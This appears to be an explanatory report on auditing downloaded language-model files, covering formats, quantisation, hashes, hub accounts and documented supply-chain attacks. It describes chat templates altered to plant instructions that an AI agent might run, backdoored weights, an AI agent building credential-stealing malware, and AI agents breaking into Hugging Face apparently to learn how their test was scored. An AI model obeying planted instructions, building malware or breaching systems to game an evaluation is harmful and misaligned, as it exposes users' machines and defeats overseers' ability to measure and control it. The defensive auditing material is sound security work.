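# Auditing downloaded AI model files: source, format and update history

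## What a downloaded model file is and how it reaches a machine

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, including Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can then run the model on it without connecting to the developer.

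A model file holds a model's weights, often with settings, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model processes) and a chat template (a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads). Few people record where a file came from, so an auditor has to work that out, along with what the file contains and what has changed since it was published. This is hard, mostly because the file on a laptop is usually not the one the developer published.

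### From the developer to the laptop

Meta releases Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights, as a folder of files. The listing in the *quantize* guide for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, shows four large files of weights, an index to them, a tokenizer, some small settings files, a licence and a use policy. The large files store the weights in tensors. A tensor is a block of numbers with a name and a shape, such as the weight matrix of one layer. Each weight in a release of this kind typically takes up 16 bits, which people in the field loosely call full precision.

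Next, a person or group called the converter turns the published weights into a form that is easier to run. A script first rewrites Meta's folder as one large file in GGUF, the single-file format that llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio and related programs use. A second program then quantises this file, which means writing a smaller one in which each weight takes fewer bits. The converter may also supply an importance matrix, a record of which weights mattered most while the model processed some sample text, so that the program can keep more precision for those weights. The same program can also overwrite the model's settings and remove whole layers. An ordinary conversion needs neither, but both are possible, so a quantised copy can differ from its original by more than rounding.

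These steps take little skill. Qwen's documentation gives each one as a single command, and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts a tool that builds quantised copies with no setup. Yet *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies that train models typically release full-precision weights and rely on community members to produce the GGUF files that users run. *PRISM* (2026), for example, lists the source of its GGUF files for seven models. Only one set came from the model's own developer, Qwen, and three converters known as bartowski, mradermacher and QuantFactory made the other six. Some converters have become large publishers. A Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks the community account Unsloth as the third-largest source of derived models on the site, behind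 Qwen and Google.

The converter uploads the result to a hub, a site that hosts model repositories, such as Hugging Face or the Ollama library. A repository is a public folder with a history, and it belongs to the account that created it. Every change to the folder adds a commit, a recorded state of the repository. A repository usually offers the same model in several file sizes. For example, one Hugging Face repository with a conversion of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version Meta trained to hold conversations, has files from 3.18 GB to 16.07 GB.

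Telling such files apart reliably requires a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing a single bit changes the hash, and two files with the same SHA-256 hash (the usual kind) can be treated as the same file. A commit also has a hash, but it identifies a state of the repository on the hub, whereas the file's hash still identifies the file after someone has renamed it, copied it to a memory stick or uploaded it somewhere else.

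Finally, a runtime, the program that opens a model file and runs the model, downloads the file to the laptop. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*, a button on the model's page sends the model to LM Studio, a desktop application built on llama.cpp. Another Hugging Face guide explains that Ollama can run any public GGUF model on the site with one command. For llama.cpp itself, Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with llama.cpp* says the user needs to provide only a repository name and a file name. A user can therefore run a model by name without inspecting anything first. Because the repository and file names don't specify a commit, the same request can download a file with different contents next month.

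By this point at least four parties are involved: the developer, the converter, the hub and the makers of the runtime. In March 2026 Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, described "a long chain of components" from different parties when explaining why local models often work poorly with coding tools (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was discussing ordinary bugs, but if those are hard to trace along this chain, deliberate changes are unlikely to be easier.

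### Why people download quantised copies

The reason is arithmetic. There are eight bits in a byte, so for eight billion weights:

- at 16 bits each, 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB
- at 4.5 bits each, 8 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 4.5 billion bytes, or 4.5 GB

The runtime has to hold the model in memory, so it needs roughly as much memory as the size of the file. On a laptop with 16 GB, the first file would leave no room for the operating system, while the second runs comfortably. The measured sizes in the llama.cpp guide agree with the calculation. Llama 3.1 8B takes 14.96 GiB at 16 bits (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), 4.17 GiB at 4.46 bits and 4.58 GiB at 4.89 bits. In the guide's test, the 4.89-bit version produced 72 tokens a second, about two and a half times as fast as the 16-bit version, which produced 29.

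The average number of bits per weight is often fractional because a quantised file stores weights in small groups, and each group needs a little extra space for the scale that turns its short codes back into approximate weights. Converters also give some tensors more bits than others. The label in a file's name, such as Q4_K_M, therefore identifies a quantisation recipe and is only a rough guide to the number of bits. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a "Q4" file of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, at 17.56 GB, which is a little over five bits per weight.

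Storing a model's weights in fewer bits loses some accuracy. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models, after aggressive quantisation, still write rare words that they can no longer define. The paper also points out that developers publish test results for the full-precision model, while millions of people run a copy that someone else quantised. This makes auditing harder, because a copy that behaves slightly differently from the original may be legitimate.

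### What the common formats hold

The hubs host other formats besides GGUF, and formats differ in what a file can do to the program that opens it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) relates a format's danger to its expressivity, meaning how many different operations a file can trigger while it loads. Pickle, Python's own object format, is at the most expressive end of that scale. Loading a pickle runs a sequence of instructions that can call nearly any Python function, including one that runs a command on the machine. Older files for PyTorch, the most widely used programming library for building models, use pickle. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safe replacement that stores only tensors and a short text header.

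The llama.cpp project introduced GGUF in August 2023 as a successor to its earlier formats, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. Its designers wanted convenience above all. The specification from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, requires that one file contain everything needed to load the model. Developers use ONNX, the last of the four formats, to move models between programming frameworks.

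| Format | What it holds | Can it carry code? | Where is the chat template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | Weights, settings and tokenizer in one file | Only the chat template, which runs in the runtime's template engine | Inside the file |
| safetensors | Tensors and a short text header | No | In a separate file beside it |
| PyTorch file in pickle | Almost any Python object, weights included | Yes, and the code can run on loading | In a separate file beside it |
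| ONNX | Weights and the graph of operations that uses them | No general code, but attackers could abuse some operations in specific settings | Normally in a separate file |

As of 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks using ONNX files. The template in a GGUF file is a program that can rewrite what the model reads, but runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, give it no access to the operating system, leaving aside bugs in the runtime itself. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, notes that safetensors and PyTorch models have the same kind of template in a neighbouring file, so an auditor who examines only the file with the weights will miss it.

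Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Often these repositories also contained a safetensors version of the same model, which somebody had added later without removing the pickle file.

### How many files there are

Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, or about ten files per repository. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantised model distributions on the site. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories as of 26 November 2026, about 7% of all 3,273,389 public model repositories. The two counts may have used slightly different methods, but taken at face value they imply that the number of GGUF repositories grew by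 about a quarter in seven months.

Many of the available files are versions of the same models. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on 22 August 2026 and grouped them by the original model that each one declared. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers, with a median of three. In 724 of the 738 cases (98.1%) where two publishers offered the same model at the same quantisation setting, they had no byte-for-byte identical files. Files differ if publishers use different sample text for the importance matrix, choose different precision for individual tensors, or merely put the settings in a different order. Each publisher's version of "Llama 3.1 8B at four bits" therefore usually has its own correct hash, and a mismatch between two publishers is not a sign of tampering.

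No one knows how many machines hold these files. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a single Llama 3.2 entry in the Ollama library with over 81 million pulls, but pulls are not a count of individual people. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, explains that automated test systems, bots and repeated requests inflate download counts. The counts can also be too low, because a company that downloads a model once and then serves it from its own storage counts as one download, however many machines it supplies. This undercount matters more to an auditor because the hub has no record of the further copies.

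### How a model file does harm

Three kinds of harm are possible: code runs on the machine, the model behaves as an attacker wants, or nobody can tell which machines are affected. A discovery in November 2026 involved all three. Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer, in a part of the file that runtimes never read. An altered chat template made the model offer the user a command that would start the trojan. In the other three, a trigger phrase caused the template to insert an instruction to download and run a script, which an AI agent with access to the machine's command line might follow.

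Five repositories is about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories on the site. That figure should be treated as a minimum, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes and would have missed a backdoor in the weights themselves (hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen). An attacker can also do damage without running any code. In experiments by Fogel and colleagues, altering the templates but not the weights cut the average accuracy of models' factual answers from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present.

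KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. This stopped new downloads from those pages but did not remove the copies already on people's disks. The German site also checked a model in the Ollama library without downloading it. It requested the model's manifest, a short list of the model's parts with their hashes, and found that the SHA-256 hash of the model file matched one of the five. The file was still available there, and its page showed 173 downloads. An organisation that had recorded the hash of every model file on its machines could have made the same comparison, but a record of only Hugging Face repository names would have missed any copy that came from Ollama.

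## How pretrained weights differ from ordinary software dependencies

Programmers have faced similar problems for years, because nearly every program relies on other people's code, usually in packages called dependencies. JavaScript programmers download packages from a public registry called npm, and Python programmers use one called PyPI. Attackers publish malicious packages on both, but a project that uses a malicious package can now receive an automatic alert. No comparable system exists for model files. In November 2026, a German website found the malicious copy in the Ollama library by comparing hashes by hand.

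### Threats that packages and models share

The supply chains for models and ordinary software look broadly similar. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares them stage by stage. Training data corresponds roughly to some of a program's dependencies, the training code to its source code, the training run to the build (the step that turns source code into a finished program), and the trained model to the finished program.

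Attackers can therefore reuse old methods, such as stealing an account. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token works like a password for software, so an attacker who had one might have been able to upload a malicious model under its owner's name. Some of the owners could change hundreds of models. Attackers have also chosen names that resemble those of well-known organisations or models, as is common on npm. A dishonest insider at a hub, or someone who had broken into it, could replace a file directly. In all these cases, as with a package, an auditor asks who controls the account and whether the file is the one its owner meant to publish.

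### The main properties compared

The differences appear when someone tries to find out what a file does or whether it is still safe to use. The table compares a well-maintained package with a typical model file as of late 2026.

| Property | npm or PyPI package | Model file | What follows for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable source | Code that a specialist can read | Numbers, plus readable settings and a chat template | Reading the file cannot rule out harmful behaviour |
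| Reproducible build | Possible if the publisher records the source and build settings | Impossible for training, possible for conversion | Nobody can check a developer's weights by repeating the training |
| Declared dependencies | A list that software reads and acts on | At best a tag that names the base model | A flaw in one model is hard to trace to its derivatives |
| Lockfile | Exact versions and hashes for a whole project | Users can pin a commit by hand | The same code may load different weights next month |
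| Version numbers | Show order and, by convention, compatibility | Names and commits, with no indication of changed behaviour | An update may alter behaviour without any error |
| Security advisories | Public databases and automatic alerts | Scanner warnings on the hub | People who hold copies hear nothing |
| Patches | A new version with a few changed lines | Usually more training, then a new conversion | Fixes are slow and expensive |
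| Removal | The registry removes the package and alerts reach its users | The hub disables the page | Copies stay in use |

Packages often fall short of this ideal. Early in 2026, for example, attackers got into the build system of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. The main advantage of packages is what people can do after such an attack.

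### Reading and rebuilding

A researcher who suspects a software package is malicious can find the lines of code that steal a password and show them to everyone else, even though few users read the code of the packages they install. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call such packages symbolic, because explicit logic specifies what they do. They class weights as trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. A GGUF file contains both kinds of object. An auditor can read its settings and chat template, but nearly all of the file is weights.

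*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, begins its account of what is different about AI with how information is stored. An ordinary program keeps sensitive information in specific places in memory, whereas a model's knowledge is distributed across a vast number of weights. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour therefore doesn't need to find a particular piece of code. It may be enough to put text on web pages that developers will later collect as training data, or to train an existing model a little further on poisoned examples and publish the result. Neither method necessarily requires skill at breaking into computers.

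The document also warns that someone could tamper with stored weights directly. It argues that a few changes might have little effect until they pass a critical threshold and alter the model dramatically, but it cites no experiment for this. Other risks it lists are instructions hidden in the documents that a model reads while in use, and models that companies build into banking or healthcare systems without proper checks. It adds that having so many parties involved makes it difficult to establish who is responsible for a failure. Much of this also applies to software packages, but a model's knowledge is distributed across its weights, which makes poisoning hard to detect once training has finished.

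Reproducible builds let an independent party check ordinary software without trusting its publisher. The party rebuilds the program from the same source code, and if the hashes match, the published program came from that source. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this works for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

Nobody can check a model's weights by repeating the training and comparing hashes, as they can with reproducible software builds. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the order in which graphics processors handle their work, together with the rounding of sums, introduces small variations that compound over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore produce different weights. If an attacker broke into a developer's training cluster and planted a backdoor, the release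 would still carry all the proper records. Repeating the training on clean machines would not expose the backdoor, because the hashes would differ even without an attack.

Conversion is more promising, since Cesarano and Monperrus count quantisation among the steps that hashes could verify. Liu and Tsai tested how far current practice allows this, using the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 held usable files. None recorded the compiler, the type of processor and the other details of the conversion program's setup. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for up to 148 of them, so most repositories lacked only a record of the software.

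Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. From the published information alone, they could not reproduce any of the four files that used the popular Q4_K_M setting. Once they supplied a compiler setting and the precision chosen for each tensor, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. The score of zero out of 198 is therefore mostly due to poor records, which converters could improve by publishing a few more details.

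### Dependencies, lockfiles and versions

Every package lists the other packages it needs. Software called a package manager reads the list, downloads those packages and repeats the process for their dependencies. Because the lists are machine-readable, Cesarano and Monperrus could trace the dependencies of 48 open-source projects used in AI systems, and they found 11,508 packages.

Nobody could count the dependencies among pretrained weights as they can for software packages. A publisher can name a model's base model in a tag, but the tag may be missing or wrong, and the relationships are more complicated than "base" suggests. A merged model combines the weights of several others, while a distilled model learns to imitate a larger one. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that works properly only with the exact model it was trained for. No package manager enforces this match,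 so a user can load an adapter onto a slightly different version and get unpredictable behaviour.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, normally with a hash, so that later installations produce the same files. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need an equivalent that also covers adapters, prompts and the other parts that have to work together. One advantage of downloading weights is that the file stays the same until somebody replaces it, whereas a model rented over the internet can change or disappear without the customer's agreement.

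Version numbers are less useful for models than for software packages. By a common convention, the first part of a package's version number changes when an update might break programs that use it. If a bad update does break a program, there is often an error message that points to the cause. A model has no number that indicates whether its behaviour has changed. After an update, it may answer some questions worse but still produce fluent text, so a user may not notice for weeks. Auditors therefore have to compare files or test the model's behaviour.

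### Advisories, patches and removal

Alerts for packages depend on a project's record of its dependencies and their versions, and on a database of advisories that each name a package and the versions affected. Dependabot, a tool from the code-sharing site GitHub, compares the two and alerts the project's owner when they match, if the owner has turned on this kind of alert.

A malicious package may be stealing passwords while people discuss it, so GitHub publishes these advisories without a human reading each one first. To limit mistakes, the process stops if a batch is unusually large, and staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that the system now covers eight package registries, including npm and PyPI, but no model hubs.

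Security advisories for software packages can specify exactly which versions are malicious. When attackers compromised axios, a popular JavaScript package, in 2026, a single advisory, MAL-2026-2307, identified both malicious versions. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* shows how a short query to a public database can check both versions at once.

The closest equivalent for models is a warning on the hub. Companies such as Protect AI and JFrog scan models on Hugging Face, and the site displays their results. However, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found no mechanism that would warn developers whose code loads a flagged model or stop the model from loading.

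Copying the package system would solve only part of the problem, because an advisory that gave a file's hash would match renamed copies but miss every converted version of the model. An effective advisory would need both hashes and a reliable record of which models were derived from which. Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable vulnerability records that include these relationships.

When someone reports a fault in a package, the maintainer changes the faulty lines and publishes a new version, sometimes within hours. Some faults in model files are equally easy to fix. A publisher can save the weights in a safer format, or replace a bad chat template without changing the weights. A fault in what the model has learned is harder to fix because there is no line to correct. The developer usually has to train the model further, check that the training has not damaged anything else, and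 release new weights. Everyone who converts the weights to other formats then has to produce new files, and every user has to download several gigabytes again.

Removing a package from a registry also leaves copies behind, and removal is useful because of the alert that goes with it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe what happens without an alert. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that people stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to the models that came from it.

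### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely developers go on using models that carry a public warning. They started with the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as of January 2026. A flag can mean that a file may run code while it loads, that the model contains unsafe operations which run later, or that its architecture has a built-in backdoor. The team searched GitHub for the exact names of these models. They also used data from Hugging Face to find derived models, and applications in Spaces, the part of the site where people host programs for others to use. They found that:

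- 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) appeared in public code, with 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories
- 68 of them appeared in repositories that also publish software, which had released 185 packages, mostly container images (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run)
- 136 had served as the base for 419 fine-tuned models, meaning models that someone had trained further for a particular purpose, and only 43 of these had a flag of their own
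- 657 appeared in the code of 1,239 hosted applications

These figures count mentions, and a mention does not prove that a program ever loads the model. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, is a tiny one from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated tests. Flags can also be wrong, as they can for packages. The public list of malicious packages that GitHub imports has a folder for withdrawn reports.

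Other errors make the totals too low. The search missed private code and names that a program assembles while running. Only 22.2% of the flagged models had a parent model listed. If that is partly because publishers left the tag empty, there are probably more than 419 derivatives. The scanner also misses some dangers, including poisoned training data. The totals are best read as a rough measure of exposure, not a count of actual attacks.

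The team then looked at how code used the models, in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests. Software replaced each flagged model's name with a marker and drew a graph of where the name went next, such as into a variable or a loading function. A second program searched the graphs for structures that recurred across projects. After removing duplicates, the team had 195 patterns, which they sorted into four groups according to what the developer had done with the name:

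- passed it straight to a function that downloads or loads the model
- stored it in a variable first
- sent it through a function of their own
- used it only if some condition held

The conditions in the last group dealt with matters such as whether a copy was already on the disk, not with security. None of the patterns contained a check of the file's hash or of where the model came from.

The study's method could have missed some precautions. For each programming library, the search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns, so a rare project that verified its files might not appear. The graphs also left out most text other than the models' names, so a developer who had pinned a model by writing a commit hash into the loading command would probably have looked the same as one who had not. The study supports the conclusion that checks are uncommon, but not that nobody makes them.

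The team also checked whether code that mentions a flagged model could load it dangerously. In code written for five common libraries, they found 554 places where a program could load a flagged model in a relevant way, and 553 of them met the conditions for the reported problem. The proportion is so high partly because the team had already excluded code that only downloads files. Still, several hundred of the mentions are more than names in a comment or a list. The team did not test whether any of that code ever ran.

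### A warning that stayed in one place

One model in the study, which Nguyen and colleagues shorten to distilbert-student, classifies text as positive or negative in tone. People had downloaded it over 655,000 times. Protect AI had flagged its older PyTorch file because loading it could run code, as is usual with pickle files. Anyone who looked up the model could have found the warning.

Most people who depended on the model had no reason to look it up. Its name appeared 594 times in 449 code repositories, including that of activepieces, an automation tool published as a container image. A company that installs such an image sees the tool's name but may never learn which models its code uses. The model also appeared in 82 hosted applications, whose visitors see only a web page.

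The fine-tuned versions show most clearly how a warning gets lost. Other people had trained 24 models from distilbert-student, with 11,925 downloads between them. Each has its own repository, and a warning on the original does not carry over. Only four of the 24 used safetensors, and the others were still in the older format. Nobody had scanned most of them, but several of those scanned had warnings about pickle. Nguyen and colleagues describe a plausible route to an attack but do not report that one took place.

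With an ordinary package, the owners of those 449 repositories could have received an alert the day it was flagged. A GGUF file in a desktop program such as LM Studio is even harder to trace than the models in the study, because there may be no code that mentions it, so a GitHub search would not find it.

### How far ordinary practice would help

Several specialists think the remedy is mostly familiar but overdue. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, writes for Google Cloud that existing security measures "should readily adapt to AI", while accepting that models are opaque and depend heavily on data. Maruseac (2024) wrote in slides for a webinar at NIST, the US standards agency, that there was "No need to reinvent the wheel for security". *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, an earlier Google white paper, says the hard-won lessons of software security can be transferred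 to AI.

These three sources are not independent, since all come from Google and Maruseac also co-wrote the paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues. But other groups have reached similar conclusions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends hashes, reproducible builds and loading models in a restricted environment, all of which are established practice for software. In March 2026 the US National Security Agency and its allies issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guidance states that general rules for managing supply-chain risk still apply.

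Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an opposing view that the tools are changing too fast for standard protections and that any workable ones would cost too much. The first objection has some force for the libraries that load models, but less for the hubs, which could introduce protections without waiting for every library to stabilize. Cost is a weak objection to the simplest measures, such as computing a hash when a file arrives.

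The study by Nguyen and colleagues partly supports both sides. Of the places they examined where software loads a model, 533 involved files that could run code when loaded. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or switched off a safeguard that the library offered, so ordinary care would have reduced the risk. The other 272 used functions with no such safeguard, so the library's makers would have to act first.

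Ordinary practice also works better for some faults than for others. Safe loading would protect against the problem reported in distilbert-student, which lies in the file format, but not against a backdoor in the weights. Liu and Tsai point out that a correct conversion of malicious weights passes every check on the conversion.

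## Source: accounts, names and signatures

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part address, such as Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Open-OSS is the account that owns the repository, and privacy-filter is the name the owner chose for the model.

Two accounts cannot have the same name at the same time, and normally only people with access to an account can change its files. An auditor can therefore tell from the address which account controls the repository today. The address is poor evidence of anything else, because anyone can open an account under an unused name and call a model whatever they like, and a different person may have run the account last year.

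### Lookalike names

The Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, copying its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the copy, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the main difference was an instruction to run a script included with the model. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list before the site removed it in May 2026.

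The copied page kept the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model, but that link proved nothing, because anyone can link to OpenAI. A link from OpenAI's website to the repository would have been good evidence, since only OpenAI could have put it there. An auditor should therefore start from the developer's site and follow its link to the hub.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories under the account anthfu, five of them with GGUF in their names. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same web address. Converters are easier to imitate than developers, because users expect OpenAI's models to come from OpenAI's account but are used to getting GGUF files from people they have never heard of.

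Models with no official version are even easier to fake, because users have no official page for comparison. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. The original developers rarely release such versions. Of the five malicious GGUF repositories Düzgün found in November 2026, at least four had one of these words in their names, according to KIberblick's list. One of them, from an account called Mir2k, also had "Huihui" in its name, presumably to suggest huihui-ai, an account that publishes models of this kind.

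Attackers have also imitated much more ordinary models. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, summarises an investigation by the company Pluto Security. From September 2026, an attacker used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The targets were people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. They may download a tiny model to see whether a new server works, and are unlikely to think hard about who made it.

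The attack worked only if the user had turned on a setting that allows Python code supplied with a model to run. The attacker's code then started before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker and disguised the program as part of the Linux operating system. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access, which an administrator might not have removed by deleting only the mining program.

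At least some of the victims seem to have been real. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The company thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, but could not identify them.

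### Copies under another owner

Pluto discovered the first wave of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts. Another 19 repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still available from an account called htt0118 when Antipov's article came out on 31 October.

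An attacker loses little when a hub closes an account. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog investigated in November 2026. A new account published a credential-stealing program disguised as Llama 3.2. An AI agent had built the program, which ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's passwords. Five hours later the same account returned under a new name and published another malicious model, for which the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

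A list of bad account names therefore goes out of date quickly, and it may not apply to other hubs. The copy that KIberblick found in the Ollama library belonged to an account called timdedid, which was also the name of an account behind some of the malicious repositories on Hugging Face. This suggested a connection, but each hub issues its own account names, so only the matching hashes proved that the files were the same.

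Most re-uploads are innocent, since converters and companies often copy models. An auditor who finds a file under an unfamiliar owner should first compare its hash with that of the file it was supposedly copied from. If the hashes match, the file is an exact copy and is as good as that file. If they differ, the auditor has to find out what the new owner changed.

### Names that change hands

The same address can also start to lead to a different owner's files. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how this happens on Hugging Face. When an owner deleted an account, its name became available again, and anybody could register it and create a model with the same name as before. Programs that still requested the old address would then download the new owner's files.

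How likely users are to notice a takeover depends on what the original owner did first. If the owner simply deleted the account, requests for its models fail with an error until somebody takes the name. If the owner first transferred the models to another account, as might happen after one company buys another, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Existing code keeps working, so nobody has a reason to update the old address in it. Once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's version without any interruption to warn them.

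Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud platforms that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models that the platform still offered even though their owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, which had limited access within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, a possible first step into the rest of that customer's systems. They removed the malicious code after each test.

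Kaggle, another Google platform, also listed several models with this weakness. On GitHub, the team found thousands of code repositories, including some well-known projects, that referred to names an attacker could register. The references were often in places a developer might not think to check, such as default settings, documentation and example notebooks.

These were demonstrations, and Saraf and Balassiano describe no criminal use of the method, but Vertex AI customers could have received a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. If a company's records list a model's source only as "Vertex AI", they omit the Hugging Face account that supplied it.

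Google responded by scanning daily for models whose owners have gone and blocking customers from deploying them. A daily scan might still miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion. When Saraf and Balassiano published in September 2025, they considered the underlying problem unsolved and recommended that users pin each model to an exact commit. This works because a commit's hash depends on the contents of the repository, so an attacker who takes over a name cannot in practice make different files with the old hash. A pinned request either fails or delivers the original files. Saraf and Balassiano also suggested keeping a checked copy of important models in the organisation's own storage, where changes to the original account cannot affect it.

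For models already in use, an auditor can look up each recorded address on the hub. If the hub redirects to another owner, the auditor then checks whether the old account still exists. If the account is gone, the address is unsafe even though it still works.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker who gets into a publisher's account can replace a model without using a lookalike or abandoned name. The address is correct and the account's history is genuine, so the only visible sign may be a new commit. Access tokens have leaked, so such attacks are possible, but there is little public evidence of how often anyone has used a leaked token to replace a well-known model.

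Attackers could use malicious models to steal credentials. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter collected browser cookies, and HiddenLayer warns that a thief with the right cookie can enter an account even if it has two-step login. A converter who tried the fake model on a work computer might have given the attacker access to repositories that thousands of people trust, although HiddenLayer does not report that this happened.

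### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

All these checks assume that the hub delivers the files the account's owner uploaded. An intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 went far enough to cast doubt on that assumption. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the site's automatic dataset processing and run code on one of its servers. From there they collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and, over a weekend, moved into several of its internal clusters.

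Hugging Face recognised from the start that the intruders were AI agents, but it did not know then that they were OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores copies of software packages. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring a test they were taking. If so, they had no obvious reason to alter anyone's models.

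Hugging Face addressed that possibility in its statement of 16 July, saying it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". It was more definite about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had verified were clean. The difference is understandable, because a limited set of its own products is much easier to check than the millions of models it hosts, which other people change every day.

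The company later published a more detailed timeline. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises it as saying that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, and no sign that the intruders had written to its databases from the machines it examined. The same commentary notes that these findings are limited. Even if no unauthorised package shipped, the intruders may have had the access to ship one.

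Hugging Face's account of the intrusion is fairly credible, because it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and brought in outside forensic specialists. Most users have to take its word, but anyone who had recorded the SHA-256 hashes of their model files before July could download the same files again and compare. A match would show that the hub was still serving the same bytes. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which matters most for those who publish models that others download.

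### Downloads, likes, badges and familiar names

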